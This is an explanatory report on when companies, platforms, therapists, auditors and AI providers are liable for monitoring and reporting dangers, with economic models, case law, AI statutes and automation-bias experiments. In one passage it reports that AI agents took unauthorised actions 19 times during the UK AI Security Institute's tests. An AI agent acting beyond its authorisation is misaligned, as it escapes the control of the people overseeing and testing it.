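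A company that loses its whole penalty discount if it fails in one duty may give up on the others. For instance, if it expects its employees to hide what they find, it has no reason to pay for monitoring. Where this is likely, Arlen and Kraakman suggest giving separate credit for monitoring and for reporting.

The American sentencing guidelines show how a discount for reporting can be too small. For a large company, reporting, cooperating and accepting responsibility might only halve the fine, so reporting saved money only if the company already had at least a 50% chance of getting caught. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, cites evidence that crimes by publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before. This fits her view that the guidelines had little effect on detection, but the evidence is indirect, since other changes could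 have cancelled out an improvement. In 1999 the Justice Department created a stronger incentive by encouraging prosecutors not to charge companies that policed themselves well.

Reducing liability in return for reporting suits an AI developer that reports its own failures better than a provider that reports its users. In Arlen and Kraakman's model, a company reports wrongs that have already happened. A provider often reports people who may never do anything wrong, and if each report reduces its liability, it will report too many. The reduction would therefore need to come with a penalty for careless reports.

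### Keeping the monitor's findings out of court

A legislature can also remove a company's incentive not to monitor by barring the use of its findings against it. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had some form of evidentiary privilege for companies' environmental audits, which generally kept the reports out of court. In the first example, a perfect privilege would keep the chance of detection at 10% even if the company monitored. The company could then expect to pay 0.6L instead of 1.0L, so it would monitor if monitoring cost less than 0.4L.

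Arlen and Kraakman object that a privilege also protects the employees who broke the law. If prosecutors cannot use the audit against them, employees have less to fear from it, and more than 6 of them may offend. The authorities also have to spend money finding out what the company already knows. And because detection remains rare, each penalty must be very large to match the harm, and some companies will be unable to pay.

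A narrower rule would let prosecutors use the findings against employees but not against the company. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would trust it, since prosecutors would have to forget what they had learned and investigate the company from scratch. Courts could avoid this problem by reducing the penalty in proportion to the increase in detection. In the example, detection triples, so the penalty would fall to a third of L, and the company would again pay 0.6L. However, courts would have to estimate the chance of detection in each case, and Arlen and Kraakman knew of no legal system that did this. Even with the reduced penalty, a company that had already found a wrong would pay less, on average, by hiding it.

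A privilege for AI safety tests would have similar advantages and disadvantages. Developers could look for dangerous behaviour without creating evidence for a future lawsuit. But people harmed by a system might never learn that its developer had seen the problem, so the privilege would shield developers from those best placed to question them.

### Penalties that destroy the company

Hamdani and Klement argue that the threat of being destroyed by a single offence can make a company monitor less carefully. Their main example is Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, which a US court convicted in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents about the energy company Enron. The fine was only $500,000, but convicted accounting firms could not audit publicly traded companies. The firm collapsed and 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court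 overturned the conviction in 2005.

They give the example of a firm with assets of 100 and two employees, each of whom will commit fraud unless the firm prevents it. Moderate monitoring prevents each fraud 20% of the time, and extensive monitoring prevents it 50% of the time. The authorities detect every fraud that occurs. The firm's expected loss depends on the rule:

| Rule | Moderate monitoring | Extensive monitoring | Gain from extensive monitoring |
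|---|---|---|---|
| One fraud destroys the firm | 96 | 75 | 21 |
| Fine of 50 for each fraud | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Only two frauds destroy the firm | 64 | 25 | 39 |

If extensive monitoring costs 25 more than moderate monitoring, the firm will choose it under either of the milder rules but not under the harshest one. Extensive monitoring often reduces the number of frauds from two to one, but this saves the firm nothing if one fraud is enough to destroy it.

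In a professional firm, the same threat can also weaken the partners' reasons to obey the law. Hamdani and Klement imagine a law firm worth 160 with two equal partners, John and Elizabeth. John could gain 30 by writing an illegal tax opinion, with a 90% chance of a conviction that would destroy the firm. If he trusts Elizabeth to obey the law, he expects the opinion to cost him 72, which is 90% of his half of the firm, so he refuses to write it. If he expects her to break the law, the firm will probably collapse anyway and his own offence adds only 7.2 to his expected loss, so he writes it. If the firm were instead fined 80 for each offence, John's half of the fine for his own offence would cost him 36 on average whatever Elizabeth did, which is enough to deter him.

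These results depend on a high chance of detection, as Hamdani and Klement acknowledge. If the authorities detected only 10% of frauds in the two-employee example, extensive monitoring would be worth about 5.6 to a firm that a single detected fraud could destroy, but only 3 to a firm that faced fines of 50. If it took two detected frauds to destroy the firm, that monitoring would be worth only 0.4. The examples also assume that nobody faces personal punishment, although a partner who might go to prison has a reason to obey the law whatever colleagues do.

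A chatbot provider with hundreds of millions of users cannot prevent every harm, so a rule that closed it down after one death would give it little reason to prevent others. Where harms are easy to detect, a fine for each one would work better. The same applies to a large auditing firm that would lose its licence after one bad certificate. But these fines work because the firms can afford them. One AI accident could cause more damage than a company is worth, and a fine that matched the damage would then destroy the company, as a closure rule would.

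### Making gatekeepers pay

So far the company has been paying for wrongs by its own people. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should also impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly benefit from it but might be able to prevent it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman sets four conditions for making such gatekeepers liable:

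1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoers.
2. The gatekeepers do not already have enough private reason to prevent it.
3. They can prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives they have.
4. Legal rules can induce them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

A user who plans a murder and expects to die in the attack meets the first condition, since no penalty will deter him. The provider's private incentives are harder to judge, because it may fear bad publicity but would get it only if someone connected the attack to its chatbot. The third condition is doubtful, because a banned user can go to another provider or run a freely available model on his own computer. The provider can still warn someone, though it would then be acting more like a witness than a gatekeeper.

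Detection has become cheaper since Kraakman wrote. Spier and Van Loo (2024) argue that online platforms can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm, and that some profit from the bad actors they host. They conclude that economics no longer justifies a broad shield against liability for platforms. Automated scanning can flag a conversation cheaply, but a person still has to decide whether the user means what they wrote.

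Even where a developer needs an auditor's approval, it can look for a lenient auditor, so liability has to apply to all auditors. Arlen and Kraakman also warn that a company can withhold crucial information from outside monitors or secretly arrange for them to monitor poorly. An auditor that had to pay for every harm after its approval would pay even when the developer had hidden the relevant facts, and might refuse to audit the riskiest systems. If it had to pay only for harm from dangers it had discovered, it would gain by running fewer tests. A duty to run specified tests and report the results would avoid both problems, but only for the dangers those tests cover.

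Liability can also give gatekeepers too much power. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article on companies that regulators require to police other businesses, warns that a badly designed system creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". A provider that could lose a lawsuit for keeping a dangerous user, but never for banning a harmless one, would have an incentive to ban both.

### How much a platform should pay

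*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that charges firms for access to its users. Some firms are safe, while others cause more harm than their business is worth. The platform can keep harmful firms out by raising its price or paying for audits that detect and block some of them. If the firms can pay for all the harm they cause, the harmful ones stay away and the platform need not be liable. Platform liability becomes useful when harmful firms are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay or can escape the courts.

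In an example that fits their model, a safe firm gains 20 from each interaction with a user and has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100. A harmful firm gains 30 but has a 50% chance of causing that harm. Each interaction with a harmful firm produces an expected net loss to society of 20, because the expected harm is 50 and the firm gains 30.

Suppose neither safe nor harmful firms can pay anything to their victims. The platform charges 20, the most that safe firms will pay. Harmful firms gain more from access and pay it too, so raising the price would drive away the safe firms first. If the platform is not liable, it earns 20 from each interaction with a harmful firm and has no reason to look for such firms.

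If the platform must pay victims the full 100, it expects to pay 50 for each interaction with a harmful firm and receives 20, so it loses 30. Since society loses only 20, the platform spends too much on audits. If it pays 80 for each harm, it expects to pay 40, loses 20, and has exactly the right incentive. Hua and Spier's general formula for the best payment in such cases is

w = d − s − (1 − θ₁/θ₂)(ŵ − s)

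Here d is the harm, s is what the firm itself pays, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances of a safe firm and a harmful firm causing harm, respectively. The threshold ŵ is the payment by firms at which safe and harmful firms gain equally from joining. In the example, ŵ is 25 and s is 0, so w is 100 − 0.8 × 25, or 80.

If firms had to pay 40 for each harm, an interaction would be worth 10 to a harmful firm and 16 to a safe one. The platform could then keep harmful firms out without audits by charging 16. If one firm in five is harmful, charging 16 also earns the platform more than charging 10 and admitting everyone, so there is no need to hold the platform liable too.

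For a chatbot provider, the users correspond to the firms, and the people those users might harm correspond to the platform's users. An attacker usually cannot compensate victims, which strengthens the case for making the provider pay. A higher subscription price is unlikely to deter someone planning a murder, so the provider has to rely on monitoring.

The reason for charging 80 instead of 100 is harder to apply to attackers. Full liability leads to too many audits in the model because the platform ignores harmful firms' gains, which Hua and Spier count as part of society's welfare. Counting those gains makes sense for a careless business that sells something people want. Few people would count an attacker's satisfaction as a benefit, and this argument for a discount fails if it is left out.

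Hua and Spier also consider online shops, where users can refuse to buy. If buyers can see how carefully the platform audits sellers and take all the possible harm into account, they will pay less on a careless platform, so liability is unnecessary. Liability becomes useful when buyers cannot see the audits or when other people suffer the harm. A hospital that buys an AI tool may be able to demand test results and negotiate a lower price, but its patients cannot. The target of a chatbot user's threat has even less connection to the purchase and no chance to refuse it.

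The basic model also assumes that audits block only harmful firms, although Hua and Spier discuss false positives in an extension. A provider that scans private conversations will sometimes ban or report harmless users, so liability for missed threats needs a matching penalty for false alarms, as does a fine for missed test conversations. Lawsuits by users may not provide that penalty, because users who never learn that someone read their conversations cannot sue.

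## What the law requires of those who find out

Courts in the United States, England and most of Canada follow the common law, under which a bystander usually has no duty to rescue a stranger. A good swimmer may watch a child drown in a pond and owe the family nothing. The rule also covers warnings, so a hotel guest who hears two people planning a murder in the next room generally doesn't have to tell anyone.

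Some European countries are stricter. Under section 138 of the German criminal code, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder while it can still be prevented, and tells neither the authorities nor the intended victim, can go to prison for up to five years.

The common-law rule does not protect people who helped create the danger, so a provider whose chatbot coached an attacker is in a weaker position than one that only read the attacker's plans. Courts also make an exception for anyone who has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the potential victim. A monitor that only watched therefore owes a duty only if a court finds such a relationship or a statute creates the duty.

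### Tarasoff and its later narrowing

The best-known case on special relationships is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be committed for observation, and Moore asked the campus police to help. The officers detained Poddar, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff.

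Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and directed that nobody take steps to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share a flat near her home, and in October Poddar killed her. This account comes from her parents' lawsuit, and the court had to accept it at that stage to decide whether they had a case.

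The court held that Tarasoff's parents had a case against the therapists. When a therapist determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should do so by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The therapists had no relationship with Tarasoff, but the court thought their relationship with Poddar was enough. It pointed out that doctors who carelessly failed to diagnose a patient's disease were already liable to people who caught it from the patient.

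The American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that these therapists had predicted the killing. It called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. It recognised that therapy depends on confidentiality, but held that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Even then, it said, a therapist should disclose only what is necessary, and do so discreetly.

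The police officers knew about the threat and had briefly held Poddar, but they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or with him. State law also protected both the officers and the therapists from liability for failing to confine him. Moore, who had done more than anyone to stop Poddar, could therefore still face a trial for not warning Tarasoff, while the officers who let Poddar go could not. Under *Tarasoff*, knowing about a threat is not enough to give someone who monitors AI users a duty.

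Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had actually predicted the violence. He rejected liability for therapists who should have predicted violence but did not, because he doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for predicting it.

Other courts soon extended the duty. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) describes a case in which a Delaware court held a psychiatrist liable for a fatal car accident that a former patient caused more than five months after leaving the hospital. Mental health professionals lobbied for statutes to limit such claims, and California passed one in 1985. Under the current text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, therapists are liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists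 fulfill the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

The statute largely adopts Mosk's position, since it makes the duty depend on what the therapist heard instead of what the therapist should have predicted. A California appeals court later widened this duty slightly in *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), holding that a threat can count even if a close relative of the patient passes it on to the therapist. Families must also prove that the failure to protect the victim was a substantial factor in the harm, according to the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist’s Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient’s Threat* (2025).

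*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 US states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that permit it and four with no such rule. Counts differ because surveyors disagree about how to classify states where courts have only hinted at a duty. The statutes also differ. New York has required therapists to report since 2013 but protects those who decide in good faith not to, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

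Therapists rarely lost the cases that reached appeal courts. Soulier and colleagues found 70 appellate cases from 1985 to 2006. Defendants won 47, plaintiffs won six, and courts sent the other 17 back for further proceedings. Appeals show little about how many therapists settled. Courts sent back half of the 14 cases from places that only permitted a warning, compared with about a fifth of the 51 from states that required one. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the difference is real, a firm duty with a clear way to fulfil it may protect a monitor better than permission to use its own judgement.

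### Lior's proposal for AI companies

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, wants courts to recognise a version of the *Tarasoff* duty for AI companies. In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), Lior limits the duty to cases where an AI system has flagged a user's behaviour and people have reviewed it. The company would then have to take reasonable steps, such as restricting the account or alerting the authorities. Lior suggests that the duty could apply first to the most serious and credible threats.

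Lior starts from the idea that a company may owe a duty to a person at risk if it has special knowledge of the danger and is in a position to address it. Most AI companies already have systems for detecting alarming conversations. The duty would also conflict less with their other obligations than it does for therapists, who must break strict confidentiality to warn anyone. Courts could ask whether a company acted carefully without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product or explaining why it produced a particular reply.

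A court would still have to find a special relationship. A provider has a continuing relationship with its users and can cut off their access, which the campus police could not do to Poddar. But it does not treat users or promise to look after them, and many use its chatbot only to draft emails. A court might find a special relationship with only some users, such as those who confide in a chatbot every night.

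Lior acknowledges that predicting violence is hard even for trained therapists, and that people who moderate conversations are not clinicians. The California court dealt with this difficulty by comparing therapists with others in their profession. Moderators have no comparable professional standard, so a court might compare a company's conduct with its own written policy, which would penalise companies for adopting strict policies. It would be easier to apply California's later test and ask whether the user communicated a serious threat.

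However, that approach would miss many dangerous users. Poddar's victim was identifiable, whereas a chatbot user may write at length about killing people without saying whom. Lior thinks courts will have to decide how specific a threat must be and whom the company should warn. If the threat is against an unnamed school, the company may only be able to warn the police.

A therapist sees dozens of patients, while the largest chatbot platforms have hundreds of millions of users, so even a low rate of false alarms could expose many harmless people to the police. Lior warns that a broad duty could also encourage companies to watch users more closely and give governments access to what they find. Weak privacy law makes the duty easier to impose, as Lior argues, but disclosure still harms the person who confided in the chatbot as much as it would under stronger law.

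Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness by companies that monitor less to avoid the duty. But under the proposed trigger, a company could avoid the duty more simply by keeping its automated flags and having nobody read them. One lawsuit alleges that Google flagged a user's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. If no employee read those flags, Lior's narrow duty would not have arisen. Starting the duty when a serious flag has gone unread for a reasonable time would close this gap.

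### Duties that begin with knowledge

US law already requires online providers to report some sexual crimes against children. Under section 2258A of Title 18, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse as soon as reasonably possible after it gains actual knowledge of the facts. Actual knowledge means being aware of something, rather than having reason to know it. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. A provider may report an offence that seems planned or imminent, but does not have to.

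Providers don't have to search for child sexual abuse material. A company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report what it has found faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or $600,000 if it has fewer. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* gives maximums of $1 million and $850,000 respectively for repeat offences. A provider that never scans its service does not break this rule by missing such material. In the economic models, such a rule discourages scanning, although many large companies scan anyway.

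Congress has a constitutional reason to leave scanning voluntary. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, but generally not by private companies. In *United States v. Richardson* (2010), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that AOL had acted as a government agent when it scanned a user's emails, partly because the law did not require AOL to scan. If Congress ordered providers to search, defendants could argue that the evidence came from a warrantless government search. A law ordering providers to search chatbot conversations for threats would face the same argument.

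Under Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for its users must promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This includes crimes that haven't happened but are likely to, whereas section 2258A lets providers decide whether to report those. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor users, so this duty also applies only to what a company happens to learn.

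Article 18 does not require the threat to be imminent, so a provider it covers would have to report some conversations that do not meet OpenAI's standard of an imminent and credible risk. But it is unclear how far the article applies to chatbots, because it covers services that store information at a user's request, and a chatbot does much more than that.

### Rules that protect those who look

In 1995 a New York court made it risky for an online service to moderate its users. Someone had posted anonymous messages on one such service, Prodigy, accusing the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. A federal court had earlier compared Prodigy's competitor CompuServe to a bookshop, which is not liable for a defamatory book if it has no reason to know what the book contains. But Prodigy screened messages for offensive words and had people enforce its guidelines, so the New York court treated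 it as a publisher, which is responsible for whatever it prints.

Congress overturned this result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and the service is not liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the protection continues even after someone tells the service about a defamatory post. Section 230 therefore lets a company look for harmful material without becoming liable for what it finds, but it also lets the company leave that material up.

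The EU's protection depends more on what a company does after it finds illegal content. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a company that stores illegal content for a user is exempt from liability unless it knows about the content and fails to remove it quickly. Article 7 adds that a company does not lose this exemption merely because it searched for illegal content carefully and in good faith, even if it missed something. It still has to act on what it finds, so searching can leave it with more to remove than a company that never looks.

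These protections may not cover chatbots, whose replies come from the provider's own system. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, note that by October 2025 no court had decided whether Section 230 applies to AI-generated content. Section 230 may also not protect a provider from a claim that it failed to warn someone. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court let a woman sue a modelling website that allegedly knew two men were using it to find victims. Section 230 did not bar her claim because it did not concern anything the site had published, but she still had to prove that the site had a duty to warn her.

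### Directors who never set up a system

In company law, by contrast, directors can be liable for having no way of finding out. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court considered whether the directors of a healthcare company were responsible for employees' illegal payments to doctors. It concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting such problems to them. The Delaware Supreme Court later held that directors are liable if they completely fail to set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

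Plaintiffs rarely meet this standard, because it requires bad faith, not just carelessness. But a shareholder's claim did proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after ice cream made by Blue Bell caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the claim because the board allegedly had no process for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk. An AI provider's board that never asked for reports about dangerous uses of its chatbot could face a similar claim.

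But directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. Any damages go to the company, so the families of people killed by its products receive nothing from the claim. Directors can also satisfy the duty with a system that works badly, as long as they made a genuine effort.

### AI laws in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires some people and companies to look for problems before anyone has reported one. It calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a deployer. For high-risk systems, such as many used in hiring, lending and medicine, it combines several duties:

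- **Design for oversight.** Under Article 14, a provider must build the system so that people can understand its limits, recognise when they are relying on it too much, override it and stop it.
- **Monitoring by deployers.** Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator.
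- **Monitoring by providers.** Under Article 72, a provider must keep collecting and analysing data about how its system performs in use.
- **Incident reports.** Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the regulator within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

A hospital that gave a radiologist ten seconds to check each scan would probably breach Article 26 if the radiologist lacked the authority to slow down. But most of these duties are not yet in force. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

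Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must assess those risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission, which has had the power to fine them since August 2026.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a usual deadline of 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for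 repeat violations.

These laws would seldom apply when a user confides a plan to kill someone. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as injuries caused by a developer losing control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A shooting that killed eight people would fall far below that threshold, even if the shooter had planned it with a chatbot's help.

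*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the California and EU rules that found other gaps. Neither set of rules requires developers to report near misses or provides a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. A monitor could therefore see the same failure many times and have no duty to tell anyone until one case was serious enough to require a report.

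Laws on companion chatbots, which users talk to as friends or partners, apply to individual conversations. California requires developers to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referral to crisis services. New York requires reasonable efforts to detect such thoughts, so its law is one of the few here that require a company to look at what users write. The company must then direct the user to help, so the law creates less risk of a mistaken police visit.

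Peart and colleagues point out that both laws cover only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, although distress can emerge gradually. They tested six models on ordinary conversations that contained five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Four models met standards set by mental health support workers in 26–59% of conversations when all five signs appeared in one message, but in only 3–6% when the signs were spread across several messages. The other two, both Claude models, did much better. The results suggest that a company could comply with a law about explicit statements and still miss many people in trouble.

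### Proposals after Tumbler Ridge

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (2026) in the House of Commons four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require chatbot operators to act "responsibly". Operators would need protocols for conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The commission could also issue guidance on when a service should contact the police, as GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* explains.

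That guidance could matter more than the bill itself, since it might set the threshold that *Tarasoff* left to juries. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* describes the scope of the obligations as largely unknown until the government writes regulations. The penalties are clearer and could reach the greater of C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, while criminal fines for the worst offences could reach C$20 million or 5%.

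Critics fear that these vague duties and large penalties will lead companies to report too much. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions* argues that companies will protect themselves by watching Canadians' conversations more closely and passing more of them to the police. As in the economic models, the outcome will depend largely on whether the commission also penalises careless reports.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill in June but said it fell short (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Days later, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that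 Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. It was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts nearly 100 US state bills specifically about chatbots in 2026. Florida's attorney general, who accuses OpenAI of facilitating a shooting at Florida State University, wants companies to pay heavy fines, pay victims and accept an outside monitor when their chatbots participate in a crime, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Because liability would depend on what the chatbot did, a provider could not avoid it by refusing to read conversations. The proposal would not help victims if the attacker had revealed a plan to a chatbot that gave no assistance.

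### Auditors and government testers

People harmed by an AI system may also want to sue an outside evaluator who tested it and missed the danger. AI laws generally give them no specific right to sue, so they must rely on ordinary negligence law. Courts have long protected auditors from claims by strangers who lost money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly certified a company's accounts were not liable for negligence to a lender who had relied on those accounts. The court feared that one mistake could otherwise expose accountants to unlimited claims from an unlimited number of people.

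Courts are more willing to allow claims for physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes she had bought because she trusted *Good Housekeeping*'s seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher. Many US courts also hold people liable if they carelessly perform a safety service for someone else and a third person gets hurt, but only if the carelessness increased the danger, they had taken over a duty owed to the injured person, or someone relied on the service.

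A patient injured by an AI tool might have a claim against an evaluator that had certified the tool as safe, if the hospital had cancelled its own checks because of the certification. The claim would be much weaker if the evaluator had run a few tests for the developer and published no conclusion about safety. An evaluator can also reduce its legal risk by promising less, but this makes its report less useful to everyone.

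EU law gives companies that certify medical devices a limited duty to investigate. After a French manufacturer sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, a German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, which had certified the manufacturer's quality system. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier has no general duty to inspect devices or make surprise visits, but must take all the steps necessary to find out whether a device meets the rules once evidence suggests that it may not. Under the ruling, national law determines when patients can claim compensation. The AI Act also uses outside certifiers for some high-risk systems, so courts could apply similar reasoning to them.

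Government testers have further protection because the US government is generally immune from claims about officials' policy choices. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected claims over a fatal aircraft fire because aviation officials had discretion to check aircraft designs only selectively. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), it allowed the family of a child who had caught polio from a vaccine to sue, because officials had allegedly licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required. Officials would probably be immune when choosing which dangers to test an AI model for, but might not be if they skipped a particular test that a statute required.

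Few governments have such statutes. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the public evaluation bodies in their sample lack the power to act on their findings, which makes it harder to blame them for not stopping a dangerous model. Testers could still be liable for harm they cause themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during its tests. If such an agent damaged someone's computers, the owner's complaint would be about something the tester did.

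### How the rules compare

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Protection for those who look | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-law bystander rule | None | None | Not needed | None |
| California therapist statute | A patient's serious threat against an identifiable victim | Reasonable efforts to protect the victim | No liability after reasonable efforts to tell the victim and police | Damages |
| Lior's proposal | Automated flag and human review | Reasonable protective steps | No duty before human review | Damages for negligence |
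| US section 2258A | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse offences | Report | Limited immunity for reporting | Up to $1 million |
| US Section 230 | None | None | Moderation does not make a service the publisher of users' posts | None |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Promptly inform the authorities | Under Article 7, good-faith searches do not forfeit the liability exemption | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
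| *Caremark* | Being a company director | Try in good faith to set up and monitor a reporting system | No liability if a good-faith system fails | Damages paid to the company |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providing or using the system | Oversee, monitor and report serious incidents | Regulators consider self-reporting when they set fines | Generally up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
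| California Senate Bill 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Canada's Bill C-34 (proposed) | Operating a chatbot service | Act responsibly and have crisis protocols | Depends on regulations | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or 5% for the worst offences |
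| Negligence law for private evaluators | Usually reliance on the evaluation | Reasonable care | Limits on claims by strangers, especially for financial loss | Damages |

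## Experiments on monitors who are held to account

Laws that penalise careless monitoring assume that people watch more closely when they expect to answer for what they miss. Psychologists have tested this on students and pilots who supervise automated equipment. Economists and political scientists have run larger trials with pollution auditors, village officials and police. Monitoring improved in some of these studies and not in others, depending on how the researchers held people to account.

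### Supervising a machine that is usually right

Many people who oversee AI watch a system that seldom fails. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did similar work. Each student steered a simulated aircraft, reported its position at points on a map and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. These students knew the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

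The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid recommended the wrong action, and students followed 3.92 of these recommendations on average, although the correct information was on their screens. Yet students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. An employer would have good reason to install such an aid, even though it made people worse at catching its mistakes.

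The students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Warning overseers that an AI system is fallible may therefore not be enough to keep them checking.

In another of Skitka's experiments, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong recommendations. Training about these errors made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations but did not reduce missed events. When Gaube and colleagues worked through the design of a hiring system with two official overseers, they noticed a related risk that each overseer might leave the checking to the other.

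Accountability had more effect, at least on students. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held students accountable for different aspects of a similar task. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors. This gives no reason to expect the same improvement when a company holds its reviewers accountable for how many cases they close.

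Professional pilots responded differently in *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making them accountable did not significantly change their performance, but those who said they felt accountable for how they flew and used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, by Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), also reported benefits among people who felt accountable.

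The link between feeling accountable and checking more often is weaker evidence than the experimental comparison, because careful pilots may be more likely to do both. Pilots already answer to airlines, regulators and passengers every working day, so having to explain themselves to a researcher may add little. The same could be true of radiologists or experienced safety engineers.

### Which kind of accountability helps

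In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes it worse. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, take more interest in how people reached a judgement than in the result, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

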